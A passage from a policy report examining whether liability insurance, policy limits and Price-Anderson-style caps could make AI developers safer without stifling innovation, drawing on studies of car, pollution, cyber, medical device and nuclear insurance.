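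Car insurance may make roads more dangerous when insurers don't monitor drivers. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory. They estimated that traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. Most collisions cost less than a policy's limit, so insurance covers damages that many drivers would otherwise have paid themselves. Drivers who worry less about ordinary collisions may also cause more fatal ones.

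Cohen and Dehejia used the compulsory insurance laws to isolate the effect of insurance, which works only if no other changes affected road deaths at the same time. Statewide totals also cannot show whether the newly insured drivers caused the extra deaths. The two studies are still compatible, because insurance can make drivers less careful on average and an insurer that monitors them can reverse some or all of that effect.

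### Factories in China

Two studies of pollution insurance in China seem to contradict each other. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared firms with and without the insurance as it spread across the country in stages. It found that firms put less effort into treating water pollution after the insurance arrived. The effect was smaller where regulators supervised firms strictly and among firms with strong environmental awareness.

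*Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* (Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, 2024) found the opposite overall effect in Shenzhen, which required electroplating and circuit board manufacturers to buy pollution insurance. The study compared these manufacturers with firms in other industries and with firms in a neighboring city that didn't have the requirement. Violations of environmental rules fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72 per cent.

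Only about half the firms bought the required insurance, but violations also fell among those that did not. In the version published in June 2026, the researchers suggest that firms expected to buy insurance eventually and knew that their past violations would affect the premium. Insured firms had about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, which the researchers tentatively attribute to moral hazard. On these figures, the prospect of a higher premium reduced violations by far more than being insured increased them.

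Another explanation is that the requirement signaled that Shenzhen's government was watching these industries, which would have frightened firms whether or not they expected to insure. The two studies also measure different outcomes, water treatment and rule violations, and a firm can change one without much change in the other. Still, the Shenzhen result suggests that a developer might improve its safety record before buying a policy if it believed insurers would later look at that record.

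### Insurers that did not monitor

Liability insurance for company directors and officers (D&O insurance) pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, often over misleading accounts. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people across the industry for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that D&O insurers neither monitored the companies they covered nor ran programs to prevent losses, even though insurers have a clear interest in how these companies are run.

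Part of the reason may be that managers choose the policy and do not much want an insurer to interfere with their work. AI company founders could have the same preference. The interviews show what insurers did, but they do not measure whether insured companies treated their shareholders worse than uninsured ones would have.

### The dispute over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison with AI that has a long record. It covers software failures and attacks, the technology changes quickly, and many customers depend on the same few suppliers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers have tried for more than two decades to reduce their customers' risk and have mostly failed.

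Cyber insurers started with little data because most companies did not have to report attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. State laws did require companies to report breaches of personal data, so the first cyber policies mostly covered those. Even after insurers had their own claims records, attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

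Cyber insurers also struggled to tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up a safeguard. A company might truthfully answer that it uses encryption while leaving its most sensitive files unencrypted. Better inspections were possible, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process and could take their business elsewhere. Most premiums therefore depended on revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium.

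Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Their claims files might have provided it, but Schwarcz and Wolff say these files often omit what protection a company had when it was attacked. After a breach, insurers' lawyers sometimes withhold findings from policyholders and may also keep them out of these files. An insurer may therefore pay hundreds of claims without learning whether, say, a firewall would have prevented them.

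Trout replies that cyber insurers priced their total losses adequately, even if they could not price each customer's risk precisely. Trout adds that insurers can still require safeguards such as multi-factor authentication.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Suppose an insurer fully covers 1,000 companies against a $1 million attack. Half use multi-factor authentication and have a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year, and the other half do not use it and have a 3 per cent chance. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, so it will stay solvent if it charges every company $20,000 plus a share of the insurer's costs. But a company that adopts multi-factor authentication gets no discount, so the pass-through is 0 and the insurer's accurate estimate of total losses does nothing to reduce attacks.

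Now suppose the safeguard costs $5,000 a year and the insurer requires it. Expected losses fall to $10 million, so the insurer can cut the premium to $10,000. Companies that have to add the safeguard pay $15,000 in all instead of $20,000, and the rest save $10,000 each. The insurer only needs to know that the safeguard is well worth $5,000, not that it cuts the risk by exactly two-thirds.

Trout's first reply shows only that cyber insurance can survive as a business. The second answers the charge that it fails to prevent harm, provided that the insurer chooses a safeguard that works and can check that customers use it properly. If half the companies installed the safeguard on their email but not on the servers that attackers target, those companies would each pay $5,000 for little or no protection. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require multi-factor authentication, encryption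 and firewalls, but doubt that insurers know which help most.

A study like the one on Michigan's fuel tanks could help settle the matter by comparing attacks on similar companies before and after their insurers imposed a condition. It would need reliable records of attacks and safeguards, which Schwarcz and Wolff say are missing.

### Reducing liability without reducing harm

An insurer profits when it pays less in claims, whether or not fewer people are hurt. The maker of the warehouse agent has a $5 million limit and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $40 million accident. If its insurer spent $10,000 on extra tests that made the accident a quarter less likely, the tests would save the insurer an average of $12,500 a year and prevent an average of $100,000 a year in harm. If the insurer instead spent the $10,000 on lawyers who managed the records so that victims were 30 per cent less likely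 to prove negligence, it would save an average of $15,000 a year and prevent no harm.

An insurer that could pay for only lawyers or harm prevention would choose the lawyers. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do this by bringing in lawyers early and requiring "symbolic safeguards" that look good in court. Insurers have less reason to favor legal defense under strict liability, where evidence of carelessness matters less.

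Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. They are more open to insurance for some AI risks. For example, they think insurers could probably predict crashes by self-driving cars, because these are visible and frequent enough to produce good data.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

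Insurance reduced harm most clearly where insurers could observe something closely related to the danger, such as the age of a tank or how a person drove. The table compares conditions in the more successful cases with those facing small AI companies and the largest developers.

| Condition | Where it held | Maker of the warehouse agent | OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer can observe the precaution | Fuel tanks, monitored cars | Often, for approval steps and logs | Only with the company's cooperation |
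| Experts know that the precaution works | Fuel tanks | For some simple safeguards | Much less often |
| Accidents are common enough to learn from | Fuel tanks, cars | For small errors | Not for catastrophes |
| Damages could exceed the company's assets | Small oil producers, many gas stations | Yes | Only in a very large disaster |
| The company needs cover to operate | Fuel tanks, Texas wells | If its customers insist | No |

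Tank leaks were far more common than major AI accidents would probably be. Michigan had about 26,000 tank sites, which would have had roughly 1,700 leaks a year at the leak rate of the early 1990s. If 20 leading AI developers each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a major accident, insurers would see one every five years on average. Engineers also knew why steel tanks leaked and that double-walled tanks would largely solve the problem. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

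Competition alone does not explain the results. Several private insurers competed for Michigan's stations and still charged according to risk, whereas competition in cyber insurance discouraged thorough inspections. A likely reason is that an insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, but has to examine a company's computers to judge their security. AI insurers might likewise base their prices on a few precautions that are easy to verify, such as a limit on what an agent can spend, but competition might discourage them from inspecting almost everything else.

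Company size also matters. Large oil producers, which could already pay for most of the damage they might do, barely changed their behavior when Texas began requiring bonds. The maker of the warehouse agent is more like the small producers, some of which improved and some of which closed. Anthropic is more like the large producers for any accident it could pay for from its own cash, so compulsory insurance would probably change its behavior less.

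Trout expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Most of the evidence here comes from smaller accidents. The average fuel leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and even the Texas blowouts were far smaller than the disasters that worry Trout. For losses in the billions, the argument relies mainly on theory and the experience of nuclear insurers.

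None of these studies compares similar firms with high and low policy limits. Michigan changed the price of cover but kept the required amount about the same, and most Texas producers went from little or no cover to a small bond. The studies therefore give a regulator good evidence that premiums should depend on risk, but almost none for choosing between a $300 million and a $3 billion limit for an AI developer.

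## How limits and premiums affect innovation

Insurance affects what AI developers create in three ways: premiums add to their costs, cover protects them from judgments that would bankrupt them, and risk-based pricing rewards them for safer designs. When Texas began requiring bonds from oil producers, some small producers closed and the environmental record improved. If insurance costs similarly drove out small AI developers, the public might lose useful products along with dangerous ones.

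The limit changes all of these effects. The maker of the warehouse agent has $20 million in assets and a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $40 million accident. At a premium of 2 per cent of the limit, a $5 million policy costs it $100,000 a year and a $40 million policy would cost $800,000. Ignoring legal fees and the retention, the accident would wipe out the developer's assets at any limit up to $20 million, so the developer needs a higher limit to avoid ruin.

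Suppose the developer could spend $600,000 on research into a design that halves the chance of the accident. With a $5 million limit and full pass-through, the new design saves the developer an average of $125,000 a year, the same as human approval would, so the research pays for itself in about five years. With a $40 million limit, the premium falls by $200,000 a year and the research pays for itself in three years. But if the insurer ignores the new design when it sets the premium, a developer with $40 million of cover gains nothing from it.

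Fear of ruin may not hold back many start-ups, because a company with few assets has little to lose. Trout notes that some scholars still expect insurance to help small companies compete, since large ones can spread their risks more easily. Insurance may matter more for winning customers. According to CSIS, businesses routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they have the right insurance. To win these customers, a developer needs only the limit they ask for.

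### Who can afford a $300 million limit

Insurers might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year for catastrophic AI cover, so a $300 million limit would cost $18 million to $30 million a year.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Premium as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 180–300% |
| $100 million | 18–30% |
| $1 billion | 1.8–3% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic's third-quarter rate in 2026) | About 0.03–0.04% |

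The General Accounting Office surveyed American organizations during a sharp rise in premiums (*Liability Insurance*, 1988). In 1986, liability insurance cost the small businesses 1.2 per cent of their receipts and the large organizations 0.6 per cent. A developer with $100 million of revenue would spend at least 15 times as large a share of its revenue on this one policy as the small businesses spent on liability insurance. If it spent 1.2 per cent of its revenue on catastrophic cover, it could buy a limit of only $12 million to $20 million.

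A limit that rises with a developer's activity would be easier for small companies to afford. If every developer needed cover equal to 20 per cent of its revenue, a developer with $100 million of revenue would need a $20 million limit and pay 1.2 to 2 per cent of its revenue in premiums. Anthropic would need a $13.6 billion limit, far more than insurers are likely to sell for this risk. If the required limit stopped rising at $500 million, roughly the most that Trout expects insurers to offer, developers with more than $2.5 billion of revenue would pay a smaller share of it as they grew.

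Scaling limits by revenue also makes sense only if small companies cause small accidents. A start-up with ten customers might build an agent that can break into computer networks, and a $2 million limit would cover little of the victims' losses. A limit based on what the agent can do and how many systems it can reach would match the risk better, but the start-up might be unable to afford the coverage.

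Large developers can also insure themselves. Suppose the claims under a $300 million policy would average $9 million a year. Anthropic could bear them itself and save the rest of the premium, $9 million to $21 million. Even a full $300 million loss would take about 0.2 per cent of the cash it reported. A start-up that needs insurance to win customers has to pay the whole premium, so the same requirement costs it more, both in dollars and as a share of revenue. Trout considers this advantage in proposing to bar pure captives from a compulsory scheme.

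But without compulsory insurance, small developers have an advantage of their own. If two developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, a developer that could pay in full expects to lose $100 million a year, whereas a developer with $50 million in assets expects to lose only $500,000. The poorer company can sell the same product more cheaply because its victims would bear most of the loss. Compulsory insurance removes this subsidy, and some of the companies it drives out may have been viable only because of the subsidy.

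### Liability costs and research spending

The main studies measure how liability affects innovation but do not compare policy limits. In a 1993 study, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the mid-1980s, using the cost of product liability insurance as a measure of each firm's exposure to lawsuits. Liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent at the average level of liability costs, but reduced research spending at very high levels.

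Both results make sense because a manufacturer facing moderately expensive lawsuits can save money by finding a safer design, but once lawsuits become expensive enough, it saves more by dropping the product.

The direction of cause is less certain. Research may raise liability costs as well as respond to them, because insurers may charge more to a company that launches many new products when they don't know how those products will perform. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, accepts that causality is hard to sort out. Viscusi also reports that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, and takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies.

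An experiment by Viscusi with state judges supports that view. He asked them to choose, on behalf of a manufacturer, which of two drugs to market. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57 per cent of the judges preferred the old one, explaining that companies receive less blame for familiar hazards. If courts treat AI this way, an insurer might charge more for a new design that is probably safer, because the premium has to reflect how courts are likely to rule as well as how likely accidents are.

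Viscusi also describes a jury that awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after the company had analyzed whether a safer door latch was worth its cost. An AI developer that estimates the chance of an accident for its insurer may worry that the estimate will appear in court.

A start-up that pays 18 to 30 per cent of its revenue in premiums would probably cut its research or leave the market, while a premium of 0.04 per cent of revenue would hardly affect Anthropic's decisions. Data on manufacturers from the 1980s do little to show where between these extremes premiums would begin to discourage AI research.

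### What happened to medical devices

The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have firmer evidence because they study changes that affected only some inventors. Their paper *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016) examines state laws between 1985 and 2005 that capped what injured people, including patients who sued doctors, could recover for pain and suffering. Patents for medical instruments fell by roughly 14 per cent in states with a cap, with most of the fall coming after five years. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall.

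In their explanation, a doctor weighs a device's benefit to patients against the risk of a lawsuit by calculating b − rH, where b is the benefit, r is the risk of a bad outcome and H is what the doctor expects a bad outcome to cost in liability. Suppose an old device has b = 0.62 and r = 0.2, and a new one is slightly less effective but safer, with b = 0.60 and r = 0.1. If H is 0.5, the new device scores 0.55 and the old one 0.52, so the doctor buys the new one. If a cap lowers H to 0.1, the new device scores 0.59 and the old one 0.60, so the doctor buys the old one and inventors have less reason to develop the safer device.

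A cap also makes doctors more willing to try a device that is riskier but much more effective. Galasso and Luo's results imply that, on average, the lost demand for safer devices outweighed this effect.

The closest parallel in AI is a hospital or law firm that remains liable for its mistakes with an AI system and will pay more for a reliable one. Galasso and Luo note that insured doctors still lose time and reputation when patients sue, so insurance does not necessarily remove the demand for safety. But the study concerns a legal cap on damages, whereas a low policy limit would leave the hospital's liability intact and could make it more eager to buy safer AI.

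Liability did far more damage to innovation when it fell on suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers then began refusing to sell materials to makers of all kinds of implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the others. A drop in demand for implants probably does not explain the result, because implant patents by US firms also fell relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere.

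DuPont's own patenting did not decline. Implants were a tiny part of its sales, so it had little to lose by leaving that market. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. Their estimate does not subtract any benefit of having fewer faulty implants.

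They say the same thing could happen in AI. If the maker of the warehouse agent went bankrupt with a $5 million policy, the fifty companies would have good reason to sue whoever supplied the underlying model. That supplier might then stop selling to start-ups in risky industries. If the start-up had a higher limit, victims would have less to collect from the supplier, which might keep selling to start-ups as a result. But the case for exempting the supplier from liability is weaker in AI, because the company that trains a model shapes how an agent built on it behaves, whereas DuPont sold a general-purpose material.

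These studies mostly concern harm to customers, who can refuse to buy a dangerous product. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) find the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and they contrast product liability with liability for harm to strangers. The fifty companies in the warehouse case had never dealt with the developer and could not have rewarded it for a safer agent. Without liability, developers would have much less reason to design agents that protect such third parties.

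### The insurance crisis of the 1980s

Liability insurance became scarce and then expensive across much of the American economy in the 1980s. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* (Viscusi, 1991) describes a shortage in the first half of the decade, when even day-care centers and playgrounds had trouble finding insurance. Prices rose steeply from 1985, after falling interest rates had reduced insurers' investment income. Total premiums for general liability rose from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to $19.5 billion in 1987.

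Insurers also rewrote their contracts. GAO's *Changes in Policies Set Limits on Risks to Insurers* lists the introduction of claims-made policies, aggregate limits on all coverage and a wider pollution exclusion. Businesses could therefore pay higher premiums for less coverage.

Most of the organizations in GAO's 1988 survey still found cover. Median premium increases for large organizations ranged from 43 to 214 per cent, depending on the kind of policy, but premiums remained a small share of their receipts. GAO thought the increases were unlikely to threaten these organizations' survival, but warned that its sample could have missed badly affected groups. Cover for environmental damage was the exception, as nearly three-quarters of the large organizations said they needed a basic policy and could not buy one.

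If insurers exclude AI, the loss of cover could be similarly concentrated. A company that sells only AI agents might have no useful policy to buy, while a supermarket that uses a chatbot could keep nearly all its other cover. A survey of ordinary businesses might therefore find few problems.

The evidence on how often liability keeps new products off the market is poor. According to the National Academies, a 1987 survey of corporate risk managers by the Conference Board, a business research group, found that product liability had little effect on American companies. The Conference Board's 1988 survey of 500 chief executives found the opposite. The Mackinac Center, an advocacy group, reports that a third of the firms in the second survey had canceled new products because of liability risks. Chief executives had an interest in persuading Congress to limit lawsuits, and may have blamed liability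 for some products that would have failed anyway.

Vaccines are a more troubling case. Viscusi reports that ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left the market because of rising liability costs. Vaccines benefit many people besides the buyer, so when a manufacturer stops production, the public can lose far more than the manufacturer does.

The history of insurance for underground fuel tanks offers some hope that coverage can return after insurers leave a market. GAO's *Superfund* (1988) found only one substantial insurer of tanks in July 1987, after at least six others had left. Insurers regarded leaks and their costs as unpredictable, according to GAO's *Insuring Underground Petroleum Tanks*. But within ten years, private insurers were covering Michigan's tanks and helping to reduce leaks. AI insurers may take longer to learn because they have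 far fewer accidents to study.

### Does missing cover slow AI, or does cheap risk subsidize it?

CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as if it were illegal. Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply. CSIS fears that AI exclusions could slow American adoption in the same way, while China's government promotes AI insurance to speed up adoption.

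The comparison with oil tankers overstates the danger. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance, but no such general rule applies to AI, so a business without cover can still choose to take the risk. AI companies have also grown quickly while insurers prepared their exclusions, but this does not disprove CSIS's argument. Existing policies still cover many AI losses, and the exclusions may matter more as those policies come up for renewal.

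Insurance might also let AI companies sell services that regulators would otherwise restrict. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) gives the example of a passenger with a $50 claim against an airline, who would not pay $500 for a lawyer but might pay $10 for an AI adviser. Requiring a lawyer to check the AI's work would raise the price again. The paper proposes insurance that compensates users for bad advice, with premiums that depend on the provider's performance.

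Suppose an AI company charges each user $10 for advice, and one user in 1,000 loses $2,000 because the advice is bad. The average loss is $2 per user, so an insurer that aims to pay half its premiums in claims would charge $4 per user, bringing the price to $14. But if one flaw misled 100,000 users at once, they would lose $200 million, and the company could hardly afford a policy with a limit that high.

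Advocates of stronger liability worry about products that are profitable only because someone else bears the risk. In the earlier example, an uninsured developer with $4 billion in assets goes ahead with a release that earns it $150 million and causes $200 million of expected harm. Canceling that release makes society $50 million better off, although it would count as lost innovation if innovation were measured by the number of new products. Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages to address a similar problem, in which developers ignore the part of a catastrophe's harm that they could never pay for.

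High premiums can also stop products that would benefit society. Suppose another product would earn its developer $15 million a year and cause $6 million of expected harm, all from a 2 per cent chance of a $300 million accident. Society would gain $9 million a year from it. If insurers charged 6 to 10 per cent of the limit because they did not understand the risk, full cover would cost at least $18 million and the developer would abandon the product. Cutting the required limit to $100 million would lower the premium to between $6 million and $10 million. The developer might then release the product if it had few assets of its own at stake, but the lower limit would also let the harmful release go ahead. Better information about the risk would help more, because an insurer that knew the expected harm was $6 million could charge closer to that amount for full cover.

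Even an accurate premium can discourage a useful product when people other than the developer receive most of the benefit. A developer that pays for all the harm a medical AI causes, but earns only a fraction of what patients gain from it, may abandon a product that would have saved lives. A subsidy would address this problem more directly than a low limit, which would also reduce the developer's incentive to make the product safe.

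### Fewer products or safer ones

New products can become safer even as companies introduce fewer of them. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the companies being sued were about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category at issue. These applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the companies' patenting did not slow. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than their earlier ones.

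The companies apparently kept inventing but delayed some launches. Lawyers often advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the new design can help persuade a jury that the old one was defective. An AI developer might delay a safer model for the same reason.

Galasso and Luo found no effect on the companies' other product categories. That result may be less reassuring for AI, because a developer may use one general model for medical advice, programming and customer service. A lawsuit over any of these uses could delay a new version for all of them.

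Some safety research would benefit every developer, but competing developers each have too little reason to pay for it. Trout cites the large upfront costs and rivals' ability to copy discoveries. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $300 million accident, and a $10 million research project would halve that chance for all of them. Together they would save an average of $15 million a year. A developer that paid for the project alone would save only $1.5 million a year and take nearly seven years to recover its money.

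An insurer that covered all ten developers could have more reason to pay for the research. With $300 million limits, the research would save the insurer $15 million in claims in the first year, which is more than it would cost. With $5 million limits, it would save only $250,000 a year. Even with $300 million limits, an insurer that covered five of the developers would save only $7.5 million in the first year, and competition might force it to lower its premiums before it recovered the rest of the research cost.

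Car insurers dealt with this problem by sharing the cost of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. According to CSIS, the institute's crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. AI insurers could also fund shared tests, but they would have to keep paying for new ones, because a test designed for today's agents may reveal little about next year's.

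## Laws that cap liability and require cover

A government that wants a risky new industry to grow can cap what the industry's companies owe after an accident. It can also require them to buy insurance, so that victims are more likely to collect what they are owed. The United States did both for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar law for AI.

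### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, electric utilities feared that one reactor accident could bankrupt them. Insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of liability cover. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total of $560 million. Amendments in 1975 began to replace the public money with payments from reactor owners.

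The Act makes the reactor's operator financially responsible for harm to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. The operator's policy covers everyone who may have contributed to the accident except the federal government. After a severe release, the operator and its insurers give up most legal defenses, so victims need only prove that the radioactive material harmed them. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

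The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Most it would pay for one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies |
| Payments collected after the accident | About $15 billion | The owners of 95 reactors, about $158 million for each reactor |
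| Surcharge of 5 per cent | About $750 million | The same owners, about $7.9 million for each reactor |
| Total cap | About $16.3 billion | |

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $10 billion of damage. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors split the other $9.5 billion equally. The operator that had the accident pays $100 million per reactor, the same as every other operator.

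Victims might wait years for some of this money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) cap each reactor's payments at $24,714,000 a year, so collecting $100 million from each would take just over four years. The rules also require owners to show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its license.

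Legal costs and compensation come out of the same money, as under a wasting policy. Once payments pass 15 per cent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan for sharing out the rest.

So far, the insurance on a single nuclear site has been enough to cover claims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled a class action. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, out of the $140 million then available.

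If damages exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law does not specify where that money would come from. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay separately for each reactor.

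### Who watches the reactors

The liability rules alone give an operator little reason to prevent a very large accident. In the $10 billion example, the operator pays 1 per cent of the damage through the shared payments. ANI covers another 5 per cent, so even a premium that perfectly matched the plant's risk would raise the operator's stake to 6 per cent.

ANI adjusts its premiums for safety through the Engineering Rating Factor, a credit or charge based on how each reactor's operating record compares with those of the other reactors ANI insures. But Arceneaux and colleagues report that a reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most. A one-reactor site paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, so even a 20 per cent credit would save its operator only about $220,000 a year.

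ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve for ten years, then refunds some of what is left if the whole industry has had few claims. Operators got back 92 per cent of the reserve from their 2008 premiums, but only 21.5 per cent from 1989. A single operator therefore barely changes its own refund by becoming safer.

Inspections probably matter more than these discounts. *Engineering for Safety*, by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), describes how ANI's engineers visit plants, recommend ways to make accidents rarer or less harmful, and gather information for setting premiums. ANI is the only pool that sells this cover, so an operator can't escape a demanding inspection by moving to another insurer, as a cyber insurance customer often can.

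The operators also insure each other against damage to their plants through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this property cover at each site, and only NEIL provides it. In 2019, NEIL also reinsured 27 per cent of ANI's liability exposure. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge members up to ten times their annual premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. A member that normally pays $5 million a year could owe another $50 million because of an accident at another operator's plant.

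NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the operators' own safety body, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout cites a case in which INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the utility's board and the NRC warnings it had ignored. The Act gives operators a strong reason to support such a body, because in the $10 billion accident the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay $9.4 billion between them.

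Trout considers this arrangement a success, and the record is good. But nobody can tell from the record how much credit the insurers deserve, because federal inspectors also monitored the plants and every operator stood to lose an expensive reactor.

### The cap as a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents. In 1998 the economists Heyes and Heyes valued the subsidy at $2.3 million a year for each reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at only $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant.

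The value of the cap depends heavily on how likely the worst accidents are. If an accident would do $90 billion of damage, $73.7 billion of that would be above today's cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident a year, the cap is worth $737,000 per reactor a year. If the chance is 1 in 30,000, it is worth about $2.5 million. Nobody knows the true chance, and sixty years with no accident of this size is too short a record to show which figure is closer.

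Estimates of the subsidy also depend on how much victims could have collected without the Act. If the operator had $20 billion in assets and insurance, victims could never have collected the full $90 billion. The cap would then cost them only $3.7 billion, the difference between $20 billion and $16.3 billion, which is an expected cost of $37,000 a year at the lower accident probability. Economists who count all the harm above the cap will report a much larger subsidy than those who count only the part that the operator and its insurers could have paid.

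The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). A lower court had found that the cap encouraged carelessness and did not ensure adequate compensation. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the cap did not make licensing less strict and that the utility itself would probably suffer the greatest damage in an accident. It also thought that a $560 million fund, along with Congress's promise to act if that was not enough, was a fair substitute for suing a company that might soon go bankrupt.

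The argument about carelessness is hard to apply to AI. American law does not require a developer to get a license before releasing a model. An AI accident can also leave the developer's property intact, whereas a meltdown destroys the operator's reactor. If an AI agent blacked out a region's power grid, its developer would still have its computers, its staff and the model. The threat of paying damages would therefore have to provide more of the incentive to take care, and a cap that was harmless for reactors might do real harm in AI.

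### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal would apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and only after a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A law might define such an event by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The $40 million warehouse accident would presumably stay under ordinary law.

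The developer would be strictly liable for these events, although it could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could claim only from the developer. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

Trout suggests, without settling on a figure, that raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers scale back their activity without making them more careful. That may be right about care, but less activity can be better for society. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and releasing it would earn the developer $500 million a year and benefit nobody else. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the release makes society worse off. With a $200 billion cap, the developer's expected damages are at most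 $200 million a year, so it releases the model anyway.

In this scheme, compulsory insurance would counter judgment-proofness and overconfidence. It would also prevent adverse selection, because careful developers could not go without cover. Trout also expects insurers to pool their money, as ANI's members do, which would make it easier for them to agree on inspections and pay for safety research. Under the proposal, insurance would supplement regulation.

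But insurers could cover only a small part of a $200 billion cap. Trout later estimated that one company could never buy more than $20 billion of cover. The nuclear scheme doesn't solve this problem, because insurance provides only about 3 per cent of its $16.3 billion. Nearly all the rest is reactor owners' promises to pay for each other's accidents.

Nuclear cover is also much cheaper than catastrophic AI cover would be. The average premium for a $500 million limit is $1.1 million, or about 0.2 per cent of the limit. At the 6 to 10 per cent that insurers have suggested for AI, the same limit would cost $30 million to $50 million a year.

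### Does a cap improve on bankruptcy?

A cap seems likely to make developers careless, but Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what they pay. On this view, a law improves matters if it sets the cap well above what developers could pay and makes them insure. The earlier model of one large accident can test this claim. If a law caps damages at C, and C is below the loss L, then C simply replaces L in the formula. The developer's yearly saving from a precaution becomes

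d × [t × min(K, C) + min(A, max(C − K, 0))]

The other symbols and figures are unchanged: a $10 billion accident, assets of A = $4 billion, a policy limit K, a pass-through t, and a $60 million precaution that lowers the yearly chance of the accident by d = 1 percentage point. The table shows the yearly saving in millions of dollars.

| Legal cap | Policy limit | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
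| None | No insurance | 40 | 40 |
| None | $4 billion | 60 | 80 |
| None | $6 billion | 70 | 100 |
| $8 billion | No insurance | 40 | 40 |
| $8 billion | $4 billion | 60 | 80 |
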